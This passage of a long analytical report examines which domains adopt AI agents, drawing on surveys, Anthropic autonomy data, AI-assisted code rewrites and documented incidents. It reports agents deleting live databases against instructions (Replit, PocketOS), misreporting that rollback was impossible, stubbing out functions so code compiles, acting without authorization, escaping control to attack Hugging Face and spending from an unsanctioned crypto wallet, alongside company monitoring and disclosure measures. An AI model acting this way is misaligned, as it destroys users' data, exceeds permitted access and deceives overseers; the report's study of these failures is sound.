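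Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that organisations scale AI in the functions with the greatest potential value for their industries. Their exhibit measures where firms use agents, not what that use is worth, so it does not establish that profit explains the pattern. Answers to a separate question about costs in the same survey fit the conclusion badly.

Among respondents whose organisations used AI in manufacturing, 37% reported that it had lowered costs there. The figures were 41% for supply chain management (the highest of any function), 33% for software engineering, 28% for IT and 25% for knowledge management. Reported savings were thus among the most common in manufacturing, which had the fewest agents, and among the least common in IT and knowledge management, which had the most.

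The comparison is limited because the cost question covers every kind of AI, including older kinds that factories have long used, for example to predict when a machine will fail. The question also counts how many respondents saw savings, without distinguishing between savings of different sizes below 10%. Firms may also want agents for reasons other than savings. Among those using AI in software engineering, 31% reported higher revenue, and 11% reported a rise of more than 10%, the largest share for any function. Still, if realised savings decided which domains got agents first, supply chains would have attracted more agents than they have.

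The ranking of industries is also uncertain because some groups in the sample are small. Only 52 respondents worked for health care providers and health insurers, and 44 for other insurers. Even in a random sample of 52, a true rate of 10% could easily appear as anything from 2% to 18%. *Agentic AI advances*, which draws on McKinsey's previous survey, lists health care among the three industries that most often reported using agents. The 2026 survey highlights only the technology industry and the media and telecommunications industry.

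In February and March, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries about AI agents. It gives results for eight sectors, five of which appear here. The third column is the total for four stages: deploying agents, scaling them across functions, coordinating them across workflows and developing multi-agent systems.

| Sector | Scaling agents across functions | Any of the four stages | Established return on AI | Planned AI spending over 12 months |
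|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and natural resources | 23% | 57% | 4% | $188 million |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 20% | 66% | 9% | $245 million |
| Manufacturing and automotive | 20% | 65% | 5% | $180 million |
| Financial services | 18% | 50% | 6% | $172 million |
| Health care | 16% | 54% | 6% | $121 million |

Energy leads when only firms at the scaling stage are counted, but technology leads when the stages are added together. Adding them assumes that each executive chose only one stage, which is consistent with the figures, though KPMG does not state it. Financial services has the lowest total of the eight sectors, although it ranks near the top for AI use in general. KPMG attributes the sector's difficulty to regulation and compliance, which would mean a high approval cost in the formula for a firm's gain.

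Manufacturing is almost level with technology in KPMG's survey, but it had the fewest agents of any function in McKinsey's. Both can be right, because a car maker can run agents in its IT department and none on the assembly line. Survey results by industry therefore cannot substitute for results by task.

McKinsey and KPMG both sell advice on adopting AI, and their surveys rely on managers' accounts of their own companies. In KPMG's survey, 75% of respondents in technology, media and telecoms said AI was delivering meaningful value, but only 9% put their organisation at the stage of established returns.

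### Expected profit and actual profit

Adoption has spread faster than measurable profit. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

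Firms that adopt AI before they see a profit may still be acting on profit they expect, but these surveys did not measure expected profit for each domain. Firms' stated reasons for adopting are a poor substitute. TechInformed reports that, in a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

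Higher profits can also lead companies to adopt AI. Yu and colleagues found that profit margins followed a J-curve, lower among firms that were starting to adopt AI and higher among those that had built it deeply into the business. They make no causal claim. A richer company can afford to experiment, and a company that sells AI may earn more because of its customers' adoption rather than its own.

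### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy is the most direct evidence on how independently agents act. It covers 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. Claude scored each call for autonomy and for risk, meaning how much harm would follow if the action went wrong. The scores below are averages for groups of similar actions.

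| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Fetching patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

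In this list, users give agents less freedom where mistakes would do more harm. But Anthropic chose examples that scored high on either autonomy or risk, and choosing them this way tends to produce such a pattern. Across all the groups, most actions were low in risk, while autonomy varied widely. A few scored high on both, such as planting hidden code to steal access keys (autonomy 8.0, risk 6.0), and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests.

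Cryptocurrency trading has high autonomy and a fairly low risk score. One possible reason is that traders bear their agents' losses themselves, so the harm to the trader is close to the total harm to society. But Claude judged each trade in isolation, so its score would not capture a loss that spread to other traders.

By contrast, the medical group has low autonomy and one of the higher risk scores. It covers only the retrieval of records at a user's request, so it doesn't measure how far agents act alone in diagnosis or treatment. A hospital could also review the agent's work in ways Anthropic can't see.

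No domain outside software accounted for more than a few percent of the calls. The rest were spread over business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance, online retail and other domains. Agents that sorted customer service requests scored above 6 for autonomy, higher than agents that deployed bug fixes.

Most calls came from agents with some safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These averages are reassuring, but people were least involved in the hardest tasks. They took some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

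Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and experienced users, who grant more freedom, probably attempt harder tasks. Either way, the finding complicates the idea that the cost of checking holds autonomy back, because some users evidently respond to that cost by checking fewer steps and letting the agent continue, as the insurer in the earlier example would.

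Claude Code's records cover whole sessions and show autonomy growing over time. The share of sessions on full automatic approval roughly doubled as users gained experience. The longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

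The longest turns changed smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. If capability alone set the limit, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic infers that users were granting less autonomy than the models could handle, and that users' trust was catching up.

### What has changed since February

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Software now reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's February figures on approval therefore describe a setup that many users have since stopped using.

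Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates autonomy from 1 to 5 by how many decisions the user leaves to Claude. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people leaving more decisions to Claude on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks.

The median conversation that produced a blog post in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of exchange, but the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A blog post made in Claude Code is worth the same and is no easier to check, so much of the difference in autonomy must come from the design of the product or the kind of person who chooses it.

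Businesses were already handing over whole tasks to AI more often than individuals were. In an earlier Economic Index report, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on its chat site.

These usage data all come from Anthropic, whose customers write a lot of code and which benefits when people trust its agents. Anthropic leaves out groups of actions with too few customers, so a rare but dangerous use would not appear. Claude did the rating, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevent it from reading most of the underlying records. The data also exclude systems that do not run on Claude, including those that steer driverless cars.

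### Can the data separate profit from ease of checking?

The domains rank differently on each measure. The investment figures in this table come from the OECD and PitchBook, survey rates from the Census Bureau, and autonomy scores from Anthropic's February study.

| Domain | Money | Use | Autonomy, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | First in 2025, counting model developers | First: 43.7% of information firms | 4.8 for deploying bug fixes |
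| Professional services, including law | No separate figure | Second: 37.6% | No figure |
| Finance | $13.1 billion for agent payment systems since 2022 | Third: 36.0% | 7.7 for cryptocurrency trading, no figure for banks |
| Health care | About $20 billion in 2025 | About average: 25.3% | 3.2 for fetching records |
| Customer service | $6.7 billion since 2022 | A few percent of agent actions at most | Above 6 for sorting requests |
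| Driverless vehicles | First from 2012 to 2022: $147.4 billion | No figure | No figure |

Software's early lead is weak evidence that profit decides which domains get autonomous AI first, because software would also come first if the order depended on how easily work can be checked. Programmers' time is expensive, but machines can also run many of the tests, and the companies that build agents employ programmers who can try them out.

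Wages offer a partial test of whether AI use follows profit. The June report matched work-related conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products to occupations. Conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as those in the worst-paid third. Marketing managers, for example, earn roughly twice as much as editors, and their conversations used about 2.5 times as many tokens. This pattern fits a profit motive, since saving an hour of better-paid work is worth more.

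Pharmacists are an exception. They earn $68 an hour, nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. This might be because a wrong dose can cause harm, or because much of the job takes place at a counter.

People in better-paid work also stayed more involved, taking 1.53 times as many turns per conversation as people in the worst-paid third. High-value work therefore seems to attract more AI use but not necessarily more autonomous use, so profit may explain how much firms use AI better than how far they let it act alone.

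In McKinsey's data on business functions, too, reported savings do not match the spread of agents. The difficulty of checking work may explain the mismatch, as a wrong order in a supply chain can take weeks to surface while a failed IT task often shows up at once. For manufacturing, KPMG instead blames old equipment and scattered data, which would keep agents out even if checking their work took no effort.

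Adoption figures show only whether the total gain from using agents was large enough, not how much of it came from the value of the task or the ease of checking the work. Suppose one task saves $30 of labour and costs $15 to check, while another saves $20 and costs $5. Leaving everything else aside, a firm gains $15 from each and should adopt agents for both at the same time, so a survey of adoption dates would find no difference between them.

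None of the surveys asked firms what they spent on checking AI's work. A better test would keep the task the same and change only the effort needed to check it. Anthropic's switch to automated review comes close, because the work in Claude Code stayed the same while approving each step took less effort. But the switch covers only one kind of work, and users who wanted more autonomy could already have it.

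## Software engineering

Software engineering is a good place to separate the effect of profit on automation from that of ease of checking. Software tasks differ greatly in how hard they are to check, while programmers' wages, licensing rules and the supply of public code stay much the same across them.

### Why agents came here first

Software, law and medicine all pay well, so high pay does not set software apart. Writing code requires no licence, so approval is almost no obstacle to using agents for it. That helps explain why software is ahead of medicine, but not why it is ahead of sales and customer service, which also require no licence and where agents do far less recorded work. Public code gave AI models a vast supply of working examples, which is much of the reason they can program at all. Statutes and court judgments are also public, but agents have spread more slowly through law.

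The people who build agents are also programmers. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, created its coding assistant Copilot with OpenAI (Aftandilian, 2024, *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)*). Claude Code began as an engineer's side project. Builders who use their own product every day find its faults without waiting for customers to complain. This probably brought the first products out sooner, but it has little bearing on how much freedom other firms give agents.

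The two remaining advantages are that people can run and test code, and that they can usually undo a change, because version control keeps every earlier state of the program. Both vary a great deal within software. A rewrite of an existing program is easy to test because the old program serves as the specification (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). A new product has no such standard, and a team may not know how it should feel to use until people try it. Some changes also can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

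Wages are about the same across these jobs, but the freedom firms give agents is not. Agents have worked for days on rewrites without a person approving each change, while agents that put bug fixes into live applications had only middling autonomy in Anthropic's February scores. High pay explains why firms want agents for programming, but ease of testing and undoing the work better explains where they let agents work alone. The comparison is imperfect because the firms that publish accounts of their rewrites have unusually good engineers and tests.

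### What coding agents earn

Sales of coding tools grew very fast once agents arrived. Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue (the current monthly rate times twelve) had passed $1 billion. Investors valued it at $29.3 billion at the time, up from $9.9 billion in June. Anthropic reported annualized revenue for Claude Code of $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. Investors valued Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, at $10.2 billion in September 2025.

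Much of this money came after people were already using the products. Copilot launched in June 2021 and had 1.8 million paying users by October 2024, according to Aftandilian. Investors in driverless cars, by contrast, put in tens of billions of dollars before many passengers could ride in one. But investors who pay 29 times annualized revenue are still relying on years of further growth.

Revenue from agents is a cost to the firms that adopt them. In June 2026 GitHub moved 4.7 million Copilot users to billing by the token, as Code Newsletter reported, and many developers objected. Users on a flat subscription pay nothing extra for another hour of an agent's work, whereas billing by the token makes the running cost visible and gives them more reason to ask whether the work is worth it.

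### Two rewrites

Before AI agents, engineers regarded rewriting a large program as a classic mistake. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a team may plan for nine months but take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. Two projects in 2026 showed that agents could make such rewrites faster.

Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had plagued it. The software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent also moved to Rust. Toub (2026), who led that work and is employed by GitHub's owner, Microsoft, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite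 of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New code in Rust | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate for doing it by hand | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | All at once | One component at a time |

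At an assumed $250,000 a year per engineer, rewriting Bun by hand would have cost $750,000, about four and a half times the AI bill. But Sumner would never have spent a year on it. Realistically, he would have left the program in Zig and kept fixing its bugs one by one. In the formula for a firm's gain, most of the return is therefore extra output, *V*, rather than saved labour, *L*. The extra output is a version of Bun that fixed 128 bugs, used less memory and ran 2 to 5% faster.

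The checks on Bun were mostly automatic. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change itself and were told to find what was wrong with it. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and ran Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms.

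Without these checks the agents would have cut corners. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some failing functions with empty ones, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. This is a small case of the "Trojan Horse" problem that Catalini and colleagues describe. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

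Nineteen known errors still got through, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust dropped a line from the finished program because the line was inside a check meant only for testing. A human or AI reviewer comparing the two versions side by side could easily miss that.

GitHub's team moved its Copilot runtime to Rust more gradually. It made 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before the code joins the main program, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it kept releasing new versions throughout. GitHub promoted the result as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026) objects in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed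 the work, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. The published cost covers tokens and about three weeks of Toub's own time, so it leaves out part of the cost of checking the code.

Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents. Sumner's employer, Anthropic, also supplied the model, so the $165,000 is what an outside customer would have paid. But smaller projects support the same conclusion. Willison quotes the developers of the Ladybird web browser, who translated 25,000 lines of code to Rust in two weeks and had expected it to take several months by hand. They required the old and new versions to produce identical output, and the component already had an extensive public test suite.

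van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernize multi-million-line systems in months. The target of that criticism was a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of a million lines per engineer per month. Sumner has since worked at roughly that pace, but with a million automatic checks to lean on. A bank or government office with an old system and few tests would have to write the tests first, and might not know what half of the system is supposed to do.

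### What controlled studies found

The rewrites had no comparison group. Controlled trials do, and their results depend heavily on the task.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The task was short, self-contained and new to everyone. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied everyday work. They gave a coding assistant to randomly chosen developers among 4,867 at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that it raised completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

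In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing organization METR report the opposite result with experts. They recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Firms that rely on their own engineers' impressions could therefore adopt agents that slow them down.

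METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which also makes the newest and most capable agents the hardest to test.

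These trials measure how long one person takes on one task, so they would miss most of the value of a project like Bun's, which nobody would have started by hand. They also miss burdens on colleagues, such as the review queues that Chen and Stratton found in firms that adopted coding agents.

### From suggestions to live systems

The first version of Copilot suggested completions for lines of code as the programmer typed, and changed nothing unless the programmer accepted them. By 2025 agents could edit many files, run commands and access the databases and servers that customers depend on. An agent with the password to a live database can do far more lasting damage than one that edits a copy of the code on a laptop. Three failures happened after agents gained this kind of access.

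In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was nine days into testing Replit's coding agent. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025). It replied to Lemkin that a rollback would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have lacked the information to answer correctly.

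Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18. Two days later, according to SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible" and offered a refund. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and built a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything. Engineers had kept test and live data apart long before AI, but Replit had let customers use an agent without that separation.

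In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to make some changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blames a person who set the access rules wrongly, and says the outage affected only a cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. No customers contacted the company about it.

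The two versions are compatible. Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the agent had the engineer's permissions, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally required, according to The Decoder. Amazon has since made that second approval mandatory for access to live systems. This is sensible whichever account is right, because it limits what an engineer or an agent can do alone.

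PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its Cursor agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent used an access key with very broad permissions to send one delete command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Within nine seconds, the command erased the live database and its backups, which were on the same storage volume.

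The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that some of the rental companies cannot operate without its software. Their losses were an externality. Railway eventually recovered the data.

Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a delete command sent directly by a program, the route agents used, took effect at once. Railway has now applied the 48-hour delay to both and is reviewing how much a single access key should allow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

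| Safeguard | Start | Before or after autonomous use? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step in Claude Code and Kiro | At launch | Before, though users can switch it off |
| Limits on what OpenAI's Codex agent can reach on a computer | Early versions | Before |
| Separate test and live databases at Replit | July 2025 | After the deletion |
| Second person's approval for live systems at Amazon | After December 2025 | After the outage |
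| 48-hour undo for commands sent by programs at Railway | April 2026 | After the deletion |
| Automated review of actions as Claude Code's default | August 2026 | After many users had switched off approval |

*The codex-rs Architecture* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex used the operating system's own barriers to confine the agent even before OpenAI rewrote Codex in Rust. Protections on the programmer's own machine thus tended to arrive with the agents, while protections around live systems arrived after something broke. One reason is that the agent's maker controls the local protections, while protecting live systems depends on hosting and database companies that had not designed their products for agents. Local protections also protect the person who chose to use the agent, whereas failures in live systems reach that person's customers.

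### Are firms becoming more careful?

The technology publication VentureBeat surveyed firms three times in the summer of 2026 about whether they let agents change live systems with automated checks but no human review. In July, 75% of respondents whose firms used autonomous agents said they already allowed some such changes or were working towards allowing them within a year. In August the figure was 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

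| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or plan live changes without human review | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent pass internal tests and then fail a customer | Half | Just under half | 61% |

The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked for firms without autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. This sample was not random, since VentureBeat's respondents are readers and panel members who chose to take part. Each month's group was also different. The August group had a higher proportion of senior buyers, but that does not explain the fall, because the share fell even more among them, from 88% to 61%.

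A drop of 19 points is larger than chance alone would usually produce, so some of it may be real. But the figure had risen by 9 points the month before, and companies rarely rewrite their rules for live systems twice in a summer. Changes in who answered probably explain part of both the rise and the drop. The "allow or plan" figure also combines firms that already permit unreviewed changes with firms that only plan to, and a plan is easier to drop than a working system. In August, only 32% of firms with agents already permitted unreviewed changes, for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were still building towards it.

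The share of respondents who expected human review to grow most among their reliability investments barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. Over the same month, use of OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59%. Firms seem to want more automated checks but trust them less as the only safeguard.

The market corrects some mistakes. Replit, Amazon and Railway all tightened their systems under pressure from customers and publicity, Replit and Railway within days. But each company fixed its own product after the damage, and other companies were slow to learn from it. In August 2025, a month after the Replit deletion, the database software company Prisma made its tool detect AI agents attempting a reset. PocketOS still lost its database the following April, through a different company's system. In July 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden,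 2026), written for Prisma, reported that agents were still wiping live databases and announced a version of the tool with no reset command.

In July, firms whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed a customer were the most likely to be removing human review, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. This may be because heavy users of agents have both more failures and more ambitious plans, or because the failures cost the firms less than the reviewers did.

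## AI research inside the companies that build AI

The companies that sell coding agents also use them to develop their next AI models. Much of that work is programming, such as writing training code and working out why a run crashed, so agents can do it for the same reasons they can do other software work. But the return is higher than for ordinary programming, and fewer outsiders can see what the agents do.

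### Why the return is so high

Few people can do AI research well, so their time is expensive. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

Companies that automate AI research probably gain more from faster progress than from saved labour. A better training method improves every product a company later builds, and a few firms are racing to have the best model. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI has made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need computing power. At that overall rate, progress that would have taken a year takes 10 to 10.4 months. A lead of two months is valuable when customers can switch to whichever model is best.

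An AI company can use its own AI with almost no approval, because it needs no regulator's permission and has no customer to persuade. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff generated 99.8% of their output tokens with its agent, Codex, and the rest with ChatGPT. Codex's share was 63% at outside organisations and 16.5% among individual users, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The research behind these figures treats OpenAI as an example of what happens when cost, access, training and reluctance mostly stop mattering. But people who choose to work at an AI company are also unusually keen on AI.

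Within OpenAI, agent use grew fastest in research. The median researcher's use rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Engineers may have started from a higher level of use, which would make their growth multiple lower.

No investment figures separate internal research from AI companies' other work, but their spending on computing gives some idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the top tenth. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it could have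 sold some of that capacity.

### What the companies measured

The companies' figures for AI's share of the work measure quite different things.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code lines merged into production that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own output with AI against without it, March 2026 | About 4 times (median) |
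| OpenAI | Agents' running time against researchers' working time, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 times |

Anthropic's 80% figure is compatible with its executives' 90% because the 90% also counts scripts and experimental code. The company warns that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the 130 research staff who estimated their own output probably overestimated it. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. OpenAI's ratio counts hours, so an agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three working days even if it produces nothing useful.

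Agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing it. Anthropic asked Claude models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and planning made up very little of what agents produced.

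### What checking costs

Some research is easy to check because its results can be scored. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so a good score did not prove that the method worked.

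Checking how agents behaved along the way is harder. AI companies train and test models on huge numbers of tasks and use AI models to grade the results. In June, an OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect but did not consistently flag how it had obtained the data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that such graders can teach models to cheat, because a model that cheats unnoticed is still rewarded.

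### Rules for release, not internal use

Most checks on an AI model begin with its release, when customers complain, outside researchers run tests and journalists write about failures. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals, although agents inside a company often have more access and fewer restrictions than the versions customers get. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies may keep their best systems unreleased to preserve a competitive advantage, which would further limit outside scrutiny.

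Three sets of rules differ in what they require for internal use:

| Rules | Status | Requirements for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, June 2026 | Voluntary | None made public |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, send the state summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Assess serious risks during development of models intended for the EU market |

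The US framework gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A 30-day window would miss much of the time that a company uses a model internally. OpenAI, for example, was already running training experiments with models of the GPT-6 Astra class in July but didn't release Astra until September 3.

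SB 53 goes furthest, requiring large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a model that breaks into a website and harms nobody would probably not count. Catastrophic risk means the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

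The EU's rules depend on a model reaching the market. According to the AI Act's recitals, the Act's duties should not apply to a model used purely for a company's internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product the company offers others and do not affect people's rights. The gap in coverage is therefore widest for models that a company never releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian and the European rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

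Outside review exists, but companies control it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automating its research. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence.

### Safeguards inside the companies

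AINews reports that OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor its internal coding agents. The company also gives staff access to some new models in stages. In one limited rollout, a model built for long tasks took actions its users had not authorized. OpenAI withdrew access, added tests based on the incidents, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored limited access, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

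At Anthropic, Claude reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its chat site. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

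The largest changes followed a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic reported similar escapes from its own tests, and both companies blamed much of this on operational mistakes that gave agents internet access and on tasks so hard that the agents tried to cheat.

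On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter limits. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such work.

OpenAI also reports that on August 7 it confined Astra to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class work fell by 59% in the training jobs the company analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Because most of the computing power remained in use, this weakens the excuse that safeguards would set a company too far back in a race. It also means that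 restricting one model does little to slow a company's research as a whole.

### Incidents and disclosure

OpenAI set up a public page for safety incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It added six cases on September 16 and introduced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its policy covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News).

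By October 16, the page listed 19 cases. Forlini reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to complete a task.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | OpenAI knew | Outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal breach | June 19 | By August 12 | Agency emailed September 10, public told September 24 |
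| Payment from the cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | July | July |
| Automated grader's attempt to file false reports | October 6 | By October 16 | By October 16 |

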